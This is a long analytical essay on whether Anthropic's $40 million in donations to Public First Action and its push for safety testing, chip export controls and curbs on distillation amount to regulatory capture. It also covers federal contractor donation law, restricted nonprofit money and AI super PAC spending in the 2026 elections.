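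Sacks explained in November why testing might favor companies like Anthropic. Large labs can absorb the fixed costs, he wrote, "especially when their product is a single model family", but the rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. If each assessment cost $1 million, a lab with one model would pay that once, while a company that sells 40 specialized versions could pay $40 million. That would happen only if the law treated each version as a separate frontier model and the company was too large to be exempt. Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring a new assessment only when a change made a model substantially more capable.

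Delays could do more damage than fees. A startup that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell would lose $60 million while waiting three months for permission to release its first model. An established company would meanwhile go on selling its previous model. An exemption for small developers also solves this, but a startup that spends over $1 billion a year on research would not qualify under Anthropic's framework.

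The leaked bill attracted nearly the opposite criticism. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would have let outside evaluators certify themselves. The article quotes Charlie Bullock of the group LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". If Bullock is right, most companies could afford the audits, and the audits would do little to protect the public. That would be a failure of the bill, and possibly a self-serving one, but it would not keep out competitors.

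Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, have more reason to worry. Claude is a closed model, available only through Anthropic or its partners. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including Sacks said it was using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

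Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He admitted that a ban would shield American labs such as Anthropic from competition, but wrote, "that has never been my goal." The policies he wanted instead included mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Even an identical test could affect closed and open-weight developers differently. If Anthropic discovers a dangerous flaw in Claude after release, it can block certain requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies, and the people who have them can remove the safeguards. A regulator would therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before an open-weight release. Anthropic would gain from that, because some of its cheapest competitors would find the test hardest to pass.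 This is the strongest version of the charge that Anthropic would benefit, although the safety argument for the rule is also strong.

### The large rivals that the rules also cover

Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are large companies. They train models with enormous computing power and have revenues far above $500 million, so the state laws and the June framework would cover them too. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. A $10 million cost would be 0.003% of that, compared with 0.14% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025. Relative to revenue, fixed compliance costs were therefore about 50 times larger for Anthropic than for Alphabet when Sacks first made his accusation, so a company trying to weaken Google would not choose them.

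Anthropic could still benefit if its large competitors had to change their practices more than it did. OpenAI's mild reaction to SB 53 suggests that this law, at least, required little change. According to VandeHei and Allen, by the end of November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were proposing shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, under which labs would prove their safeguards before going further. Brockman was one of the main donors to Leading the Future, which had spent the year campaigning for lighter rules.

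If the leading labs now agree on regulation, the worry about smaller companies becomes more serious, because the labs could all gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. That would fit the pattern Stigler described much better than a scheme by Anthropic alone would. It would also make the donation a strange investment for a purely self-interested company, since OpenAI and Google would get the same protection without paying for the campaign. Still, $20 million was less than 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue even in October 2025, and a company might well pay that much for a benefit it had to share.

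## The charge over chip export controls

Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade group Chamber of Progress, complained that Public First Action was becoming a way for Anthropic to pursue its quarrel with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Unlike California's safety law, which binds Anthropic as well as its rivals, the chip export controls that Anthropic also asked for in February restrict what Nvidia may sell and what Chinese developers may buy, but leave Anthropic free to buy chips as before.

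Kovacevich speaks for Chamber of Progress, which has received money from companies on several sides of that dispute. He used to lead Google's policy team, and Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) names Amazon, Google, Facebook and Uber among the group's first corporate funders. Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have also funded it. Google and Amazon make chips that compete with Nvidia's, and both have invested in Anthropic. According to the group's own description in The National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*, its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Still, the group is not a neutral observer here, because it has taken Nvidia's money.

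### The Ricketts advertisement

The best evidence for Kovacevich's complaint is the network's first advertisement for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Birnbaum reported that it promoted the senator's support for export controls that keep AI chips from adversaries such as China. Defending Our Values, the network's Republican super PAC, spent $262,625 to help Ricketts in the Republican primary, according to Citation Needed.

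Ricketts chairs the Senate subcommittee on East Asia. On 2 December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, urged the subcommittee to resist sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Two days later, Ricketts's office announced a bill to write the Trump administration's existing chip limits into law (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025). The advertisement appeared ten weeks after that.

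The dates show that Ricketts already agreed with Anthropic when the network rewarded him, so they are not evidence that the money changed his position. Most political groups support politicians who already agree with them. Ricketts also had support from more than one side, since Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Microsoft and two other companies, or their executives, gave him $86,500 directly. The network's other advertisement that day, for Marsha Blackburn, was not about chips. Anthropic has since said that its money could not pay for either kind of election work.

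The dispute over chip export controls predates Public First Action. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to tighten controls on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip then on sale in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). Anthropic also defended the Diffusion Framework, a Biden administration plan to license chip exports worldwide. In response, Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", Fortune reported in May 2025. Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company." When the Trump administration reversed its restrictions on the H20 that summer, Anthropic objected again in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*.

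Public First Action took up a cause that Anthropic had been pursuing for months, and Kovacevich is right to that extent. But the word "vehicle" implies that the group would not otherwise have cared about chips, and the advertisement alone can't show that.

### Weaker competitors and cheaper chips

Export controls could help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors. A developer with fewer advanced chips can run fewer experiments and must train smaller models or spend longer training large ones. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, which businesses can use for much less than Anthropic charges. If the next such model is six months late, some businesses will keep paying for Claude in the meantime. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI* (2026) notes that delays in China would give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep professional customers.

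Chip controls can't do much about models that have already been released. An American company can run Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on American chips. Cheap models may also threaten Anthropic less than their test scores suggest. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put Anthropic's share of the market for business coding tools at 54% and argued that customers had built Claude Code too deeply into their systems to switch easily. But PitchBook was comparing Anthropic with open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek, which were weaker competitors than Kimi K3.

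Anthropic could also gain as a buyer of chips, because more are left for everyone else if Chinese companies can't rent Nvidia's. The B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). By then, Asian data centers that had counted on Chinese customers were offering spare capacity to American ones. A company renting 10,000 of these chips all year would save about $46 million at the lower price, more than Anthropic's two donations combined.

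That calculation probably overstates the effect of the controls. The price began falling in October, before the government announced its new rule on overseas data centers, and in late November it was still 58% higher than a year earlier. New orders for the B300 were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Large developers also buy much of their computing power on long contracts, which a month's change in rental prices doesn't affect. Any saving would also go to OpenAI, Google and Meta.

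### The request to curb distillation

When Anthropic gave its second $20 million in July 2026, it also asked policymakers to "curb illicit model access and distillation attacks." In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently, so it can partly make up for a shortage of chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models for distillation.

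Anthropic has a more obvious commercial interest in stopping distillation than in controlling chip exports. A competitor that distills Claude gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's research for the price of using the product, and any company would want to stop that. There is also a security argument, because chip controls achieve less if Chinese developers can copy the models that American companies built with those chips.

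The effect of a law against distillation would depend largely on how it defined the term. The security argument would support a ban on using fake accounts to collect millions of answers for a Chinese developer. If the ban covered all training on another company's outputs, it could also stop American startups and university researchers from training models this way, and would protect Anthropic from competitors who pose no threat to national security. Anthropic's July announcement did not propose a definition.

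### What Anthropic has given up

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or another restricted region. Chhabra told the senators that no other frontier developer had done this. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That would be a few percent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Outsiders can't check Amodei's figure, and the ban also helps Anthropic by making Claude harder to distill. But a company interested only in sales could have campaigned for chip controls and kept these customers.

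Anthropic also took a risk by opposing Nvidia, a company it depends on. Nvidia sells it chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. When chips are scarce, a supplier can choose which customers to serve first. The risk is smaller for Anthropic than for most developers because it also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic itself, ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic abruptly disabled both, Bracy reported in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America*, mocked the company for protesting after it had lobbied for controls on chips that its competitors rely on. The criticism of its consistency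 has some merit, although selling a chip to a Chinese developer and letting a Canadian employee use Claude carry very different risks.

### The security case

Anthropic made its fullest argument for the controls in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. *2028* argues that Chinese developers have plenty of talent, data and electricity, and that computing power limits them most. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the remaining loopholes and curbed distillation.

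Anthropic wants that lead because the Chinese government already uses AI for censorship, surveillance and hacking, and its army is buying commercial models. It also worries that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, according to the paper. In a US government test using a common trick for defeating safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

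These figures support the claim that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but offer less support for the idea that a longer American lead would make American companies more careful, since those companies also race one another. Some observers fear that controls will push China to develop better chips of its own, though Anthropic sees little evidence of this so far.

The paper also describes the worldwide spread of American AI as a security goal and China's "subsidized, low-cost AI" as a threat to it. On that view, when a customer in Brazil or Indonesia chooses Claude over Kimi, the choice helps both national security and Anthropic's revenue. Someone who doubts Anthropic's motives will find nowhere in the argument where the two interests diverge.

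Many supporters of the controls have no evident stake in Anthropic. Feith (2026) estimated in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that controls were helping to widen the gap. *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?* (2026), which makes a conservative case in The Daily Signal, backs a bill to ban sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. It also backs the MATCH Act, which Ricketts sponsors in the Senate and which would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, including those from allied countries, as his office explained in *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race* (2026).

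The Trump administration is perhaps the most telling supporter of chip export controls, because it had little reason to do Anthropic a favor. Within a year it had declared the company a supply chain risk and restricted its models. In November 2026 it still adopted one of the controls Anthropic had sought. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

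### Whether controls slow Chinese developers

Before that rule, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips would reach it, far fewer than a leading developer needs. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

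Within days of the announcement, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Lim (2026) reported in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that DeepSeek had also begun cutting off long conversations for users who don't pay, to save scarce computing power.

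Distillation safeguards may have mattered as much as chips. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November date for its GLM-5.5 model, and one of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' increasingly effective defenses. That supports Anthropic's view that distillation matters, but it also suggests that companies can do a good deal about it without a new law. Z.AI meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says its new design lets it match models around three or four times its size. If so, Chinese developers are also learning to build more efficient models because of the chip shortage.

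Restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract for 32 servers containing chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell there. Moonshot disputes the documents. A B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the gray market in Shenzhen, which suggests that smuggling continues but that the controls have made the chips expensive.

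There is good evidence that Chinese developers are short of computing power, but the evidence that this will delay their best models is mostly forecasts. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 despite nearly four years of controls. Anthropic attributes such successes to loopholes, distillation and talent, which is plausible but hard to disprove. The new rule allows a better test. On Moonshot's usual schedule, a successor to Kimi K3 would be due around January 2027, so a delay until the summer would suggest that the controls work.

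### Capture, advantage or shared interest

The chip controls look more like a shared interest than regulatory capture. Anthropic probably benefits from them, but so do its largest American competitors, and officials hostile to Anthropic want them for their own reasons. Controls on the best chips would be capture in the strict sense only if the security case for them were much weaker than it appears.

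Anthropic's request on distillation is closer to seeking an ordinary commercial advantage. The company is asking the government to help protect its product, and the public shares that interest only where copying the product creates a real danger. A broad ban that also covered American researchers would be the clearest example of regulatory capture in this part of Anthropic's program.

Both policies have costs that Anthropic doesn't bear. Nvidia loses sales, and businesses that would have used a cheaper Chinese model have to wait for it or pay more. Those losses may be worth accepting for security, but Anthropic profits from some of them, so legislators should not rely on its judgment of the tradeoff.

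## Federal contractor law and whether the money could reach elections

Before Anthropic gave Public First Action any money, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* warned that such a gift could get around federal election law. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and federal contractors may not give to candidates for federal office or to the committees that support them. Anthropic could, however, give to a 501(c)(4), which could pass the money to a super PAC without naming the company. The New York Times had reported on 25 November that senior employees at Anthropic were discussing ways to spend money on politics. Brad Carson and a spokesperson for the new network would not rule out taking Anthropic's money when the Washington Examiner asked them to.

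The ban on contractors' donations is meant to stop companies from buying government work. Campaign Legal Center's *Contractor Violated Federal Law With Pro-DeSantis Super PAC Contribution* defends it as protection against both corruption and the appearance of corruption. Anthropic's donation was unlikely to be an attempt to win contracts, since it paid for a campaign that the White House disliked. By March, Anthropic was also suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply chain risk, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported. But the ban applies whether or not a donor expects a favor, so Anthropic still had to comply.

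### What the ban covers

*Contributions by Government contractors* (2014), a section of the United States Code, forbids a federal contractor to contribute "directly or indirectly" to any party, committee or candidate, or "to any person for any political purpose or use." The ban applies from the start of negotiations over a contract until the work is finished or the negotiations end, whichever is later. It almost certainly covered Anthropic in February 2026. Whether it still did in July, when Anthropic gave the second $20 million, is less clear because of the company's break with the Pentagon, though a contract with any other federal agency would have been enough for the ban to apply.

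The ban matters to a corporation mainly because it covers contributions to super PACs. No corporation may give directly to a federal candidate, but since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, corporations without federal contracts have been able to give super PACs unlimited amounts. Federal contractors still can't, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* points out.

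The ban has some wide exceptions. It does not apply to state or local elections, and a contractor's employees may give their own money, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Federal government contractors*. A contractor may also run a political action committee that its employees fund. Anthropic set one up, called AnthroPAC, on 3 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Each employee can give it at most $5,000 a year, so 4,000 employees would have to give the maximum to match the company's February donation.

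The law is harder to apply when a contractor gives to a nonprofit that does some election work. Craig Holman, who lobbies on campaign finance for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that a contractor would still break the law by earmarking its gift for the super PAC. A contractor that gave without instructions would be much harder to catch, because nobody could easily show that the super PAC received its money. Anthropic turned out to have forbidden the nonprofit to use its gift in the way that would have been illegal. If the nonprofit obeyed that condition, the donation was probably lawful.

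Some lawyers doubt that the ban on contractors' gifts to super PACs is constitutional. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most limits on political spending, argued to the commission that courts have found too little risk of corruption in such gifts to justify a blanket ban. It quoted a federal district court that saw "substantial doubt" about the rule, but that court did not have to decide the question. The ban is still in effect.

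### Small fines and a commission that can't meet

Contractors have often ignored the ban. In *Government Contractors Are Making Political Contributions, Despite Longstanding Ban*, Shaw (2019) found that at least seven companies with active federal contracts gave to political committees in the 2018 election cycle. The first fine for a contractor's gift to a super PAC was $34,000 for a $200,000 contribution, according to the National Law Review. The Hamilton Company later paid $56,000 for giving $300,000 in the 2020 cycle.

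Those fines were 17% and 19% of the contributions. At the same rates, the fine for an illegal gift of $20 million would have been between $3.4 million and $3.7 million, a little more than Anthropic spent on registered lobbying in 2025. Indirect gifts carry even less risk. Holman said that none of the many complaints he had filed about them had led to enforcement.

The Washington Examiner also cited Koch Industries, drawing on an account by Taylor Lincoln of Public Citizen. In the 2012 election cycle, Koch put $274 million through nonprofits that don't disclose their donors, while its subsidiary Georgia-Pacific had more than $50 million in contracts to supply the Defense Department with toilet paper. Two of the nonprofits paid fines totaling $190,000 for reporting failures. The Koch case is a weaker example of lawbreaking than it appears, because the commission has applied the ban only to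 the legal entity that holds the contract, not to its parent company. The AI search company Perplexity, a federal contractor, used a similar gap to help Anthropic's opponents. It gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a separate entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer.

The commission could not enforce the law when Anthropic made its donation because it lacked a quorum. It needs four members to act, as its chair, Broussard (2026), reminded the White House and the Senate at the end of April in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*. It had lost its quorum a year earlier, before Anthropic won the Pentagon contract. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) reported that it had only two members by October. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a December New York Times report that dozens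 of pending complaints would probably be dismissed.

The lack of any ruling against Anthropic is therefore no evidence that it complied. The company restricted the gift when breaking the rule would have carried little risk, which counts slightly in its favor, but its public fight with the Pentagon gave it other reasons to be careful.

### The restriction that neither side mentioned

Anthropic did not disclose the restriction on its February gift until April, when Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the contractor ban. Public First Action had not mentioned the restriction either. Transformer acknowledged that it had shared the general assumption that Anthropic was paying for election campaigns.

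The mistake probably helped the network. As Transformer argued, politicians might have felt safer supporting AI rules if they believed they had Anthropic's money behind them, and Leading the Future seemed to face a richer opponent than it did. Other donors may also have been attracted because a fast-growing company appeared to be backing the network. Public First Action could get these benefits without spending any of Anthropic's money on a campaign.

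There is no evidence that Anthropic planned it that way. Its announcement described public education and policy work, which fits the restriction, and the company may have seen no reason to publish the terms of a gift. But even if the donation was entirely legal, it is fair to criticize Anthropic for leaving a widespread and useful error uncorrected for two months while asking for more transparency from its own industry.

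Anthropic wrote in its July announcement that the bar on election use covered both donations and extended to state and local races. In April, its spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections, the only ones the contractor ban covers. Either the first donation carried the wider restriction from the start or Anthropic added it later.

The difference matters for one of the network's first advertisements because Marsha Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee, a state office. A federal contractor could lawfully have paid for advertisements in that race. The April statement did not rule this out, but the July statement did. If the wider restriction applied from the beginning, other donors must have paid for anything the network did to help her win.

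Anthropic has not published either gift agreement, so outsiders can't check when the restriction took effect or how it defines influencing an election, and they have to rely on Public First Action to keep the money separate. Press coverage changed somewhat after April. In February, Reuters had reported that Anthropic would back candidates, but its *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) described the recipient of the second gift as a "lobbying organization". In late September, however, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) still included Anthropic among the donors in "an open effort to elect candidates", without distinguishing money that could pay for campaigns from money that could not.

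### Advertisements that name a politician

In early 2026, Public First Action ran an advertisement that told viewers "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." An ordinary viewer could easily take this for a campaign advertisement, but legally it may not have been one, because it asked people to call Gottheimer and did not tell them how to vote.

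Federal election law and tax law test such an advertisement differently. The Federal Election Commission treats it as an independent expenditure, which contractors may not make, if it "expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate" and the group did not coordinate it with the campaign. Calling Gottheimer the kind of leader New Jersey needs is close to express advocacy but does not clearly qualify. The IRS considers whether the nonprofit is engaging in political activity on behalf of a candidate, and Transformer judged that this advertisement would not necessarily count.

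Nobody has reported whether Anthropic's money paid for the Gottheimer advertisement. If it did, Anthropic's own restriction could be harder to satisfy than either legal test. The company said its money could not be used "to influence the election of any candidate". Praising a congressman on television in an election year may well help him win, whatever the script asks viewers to do. If the gift agreement uses those words in their ordinary sense, it barred using the money for the advertisement, but if it uses the legal definitions, Public First Action could spend all $40 million on similar advertisements.

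This is the weakest point in Anthropic's assurance that its money stays out of elections. The company could settle the matter by publishing the clause or stating whether it allows advertisements that praise a candidate by name.

### How restricted money can make room for election spending

Even if Public First Action strictly obeyed the restriction, Anthropic's money could still have made more election spending possible, most simply by freeing up other donors' money. If one donor covers a nonprofit's staff, polling and policy research, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

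Under tax law, election work cannot be the "primary" activity of a 501(c)(4). Transformer reports that people have usually taken this to mean less than half of the group's spending. On that reading, every dollar the group spends on something else raises the amount it can spend on elections.

Suppose a hypothetical group spends $100 million in a year, including $40 million from a donor who forbids its use on elections. The group may spend just under $50 million on elections, and its $60 million of unrestricted money is enough to cover that. Without the restricted donation, it would have spent $60 million in total, and its limit would have been just under $30 million. The donation therefore lets the group spend another $20 million on elections, even though none of the donation itself pays for election work.

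The table keeps the unrestricted money at $60 million and varies the restricted donation.

| Restricted money | Total spending | Most the group can spend on elections |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 million | just under $30 million |
| $20 million | $80 million | just under $40 million |
| $40 million | $100 million | just under $50 million |
| $60 million | $120 million | just under $60 million |
| $80 million | $140 million | $60 million |

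Each restricted dollar allows another 50 cents of election spending until the unrestricted money runs out. After that, more restricted money doesn't allow any more election spending.

No campaign finance lawyer seems to have made this argument publicly about Anthropic's gift. The 50% figure is a customary reading of the word "primary", so the real limit could be lower, and the group's lawyers might choose to stay well below it. The argument would also be hard to turn into a complaint under the contractor ban, since none of the donor's own dollars would reach a campaign.

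The real amounts are close to the invented ones. Public First Action had raised at least $80 million by the end of June, and Anthropic's second gift three weeks later brought the total to at least $100 million, of which $40 million is restricted. But these are sums raised rather than spent, and the $80 million may include gifts made directly to the super PACs.

The effect would have occurred only if the group came near its limit, and it may not have. The network's super PACs had spent $23.3 million by October, according to Citation Needed. Without Anthropic, Public First Action would still have raised about $60 million by the end of June. If it had spent all of that, it could have put almost $30 million into elections, enough to cover everything the super PACs had spent, even if they had no other source of money. But if it had spent only $30 million, its limit would have been about $15 million,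 and Anthropic's donations could have made a difference. The nonprofit's tax filings should eventually show its total spending, but not what it would have done without Anthropic.

A donor who wants to pay for elections can always give directly to a super PAC, which has no such limit but must publish the donor's name. Restricted money therefore makes room for election spending by people who want to stay anonymous.

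### The race in New York's 12th district

The network's largest campaign supported Alex Bores in the Democratic primary in Manhattan. It began with $450,000, which Bloomberg attributed in February to a political action committee "backed by Anthropic PBC". Given the restriction, that description was wrong if it meant that Anthropic's money was paying for the advertisements.

By the June primary, the two AI networks had spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to calculations from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Citation Needed attributes $13.2 million of that to the Public First network, which supported Bores and had put more than half of its candidate spending through October into his race. Leading the Future spent the other $8.1 million opposing him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts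 the spending for Bores higher, at about $15 million. By either estimate, Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by more than 60%.

He still finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a vote against AI rules. But it was a defeat for the network, and Leading the Future could tell other legislators that it had stopped the sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

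In the Manhattan race, donors other than Anthropic paid for a bigger campaign than Leading the Future's. Transformer had suggested in April that the network might turn out to be "a paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for campaigns, but the race showed otherwise in at least one district. Anthropic's well-publicized support may still have encouraged some of the other donors to give.

Public records don't fully show who those donors were. Transformer found in the April filings that Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. If the nonprofit kept to the restriction, all of that money must have come from donors other than Anthropic. The tracker at Citation Needed lists only $2.9 million in contributions to Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic super PAC, but $16 million in spending.

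These figures make it plausible that Anthropic's money stayed out of the race, though they don't confirm it. By the end of June, the network had about $60 million from sources other than Anthropic, enough to pay for the whole Bores campaign several times over.

### Personal donations from Anthropic's executives and staff

Some money from people at Anthropic went into elections, openly and legally. In May, Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, the network's bipartisan super PAC. Unlike the company's donations, his gift could pay for advertisements for or against candidates. It became public in July, when the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported on the group's new filings.

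Five other employees gave another $2.15 million in total, according to Citation Needed's tracker. Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000, Nicholas Joseph $250,000 and Adam Jermyn $5,000. The tracker dates all five gifts to June, the month of the Manhattan primary, although the April filings already listed Lofgren and Leike as donors. These gifts and Amodei's $1 million make up about a quarter of the $12.9 million in contributions that the tracker lists for the three super PACs.

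Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave to Republicans outside the network. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, reported $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Blackburn's campaign for governor. Shultz notes that Brown had not given to Republicans before and connects the change to Anthropic's attempts to improve relations with the Trump administration. This is a reasonable guess about Brown's motives. If it is right, these donations looked more like ordinary corporate politics than anything the company gave to Public First Action.

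Contractor law treats all of these gifts as private, and for good reason. People shouldn't lose the right to support a candidate because they work for a company that sells to the government. Most of the named donors are researchers, and they may well care about AI safety for its own sake. But their wealth probably depends heavily on Anthropic's success, and a chief executive's million dollars looks much the same to a candidate whether it comes from a personal or a company account.

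Treating Greg Brockman's personal donations as OpenAI's but Amodei's as private would be inconsistent. The main difference is scale, since Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future at least 25 times as much. Anthropic's corporate donations were barred from elections, but its leaders did not stay out of them.

### What the spending achieved by November

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, about 42% of it on the Bores race. They then became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts attributed this to public anger over data centers and the threat to jobs, which had made the AI industry's support a liability for some candidates.

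AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, and most of the Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. Leading the Future had the most expensive loss. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

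That was a generous reading, since Democrats did well across the country that night. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that it was unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results. They cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. The center favors AI regulation, which makes their caution more credible than Public First's celebration.

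The results give critics little reason to think that either network bought control of AI policy through elections. In July, CNBC (2026) described the companies as preparing to shape the first national AI legislation. They could still do so, because winning legislators may remember who helped them, and legislators who watched the Bores race may worry about who might attack them next. Anthropic's $40 million is better suited to the period after an election, when Congress is writing bills and the restriction leaves Public First Action free to campaign for or against them.

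## Undisclosed donors and the objection to industry money on both sides

Someone could agree with every policy Anthropic supports and still object to how the Public First network raises its money. In April 2026, Transformer complained that the network was hiding some of its donors. Campaign finance groups object more broadly to AI companies and their investors having so much influence over the laws that govern them, whichever laws they prefer.

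### The $5.5 million from unnamed donors

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer found it ironic that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs without revealing who gave the money.

The figure comes from the super PACs' quarterly filings, in which they must disclose their donors. The filings list six individuals who gave directly and Public First Action itself, which gave at least $5.5 million. Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, and it had barred its $20 million from being passed to a super PAC, so the $5.5 million should have come from other donors.

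The filings don't show how many people gave that money, which could have come from one donor or several hundred. Some donors may have expected the nonprofit to spend their gifts on research or public education. The total probably grew after April, since the super PACs kept spending into the fall.

Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 directly and was the network's largest named individual donor at the time. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard." It is standard in Washington, but that is a weak defense for a group that wants AI companies to disclose more than they usually do, because those companies could also say that secrecy was standard in their industry.

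A better defense is that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes, as Transformer acknowledged. Safety reports help the public judge whether an AI model is dangerous, while donor lists help prevent corruption and show voters who is trying to persuade them. Some donors may also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as working for a company that opposes regulation or fearing an administration that had just declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Public First Action gave neither reason and told Transformer that it does not comment on its donors.

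Anthropic has a stronger defense than the nonprofit, because it announced its own gift without being legally required to and does not control what other donors reveal. But a $20 million donor can set conditions, and Anthropic did set one about elections. It could also have asked Public First Action to name the donors whose money went to super PACs. There is no sign that it did, even when it gave another $20 million in July, three months after Transformer's criticism.

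### What Leading the Future discloses

Leading the Future was more open about its donors. Transformer found that the super PAC named all of them and took no money from a nonprofit that could hide them. It does give money to a nonprofit, Build American AI, which almost certainly has other donors that it does not name. In April, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) funding super PACs. Voters could therefore trace the money behind Leading the Future's advertisements to Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, but some of the money behind its opponents' advertisements only as far as Public First Action.

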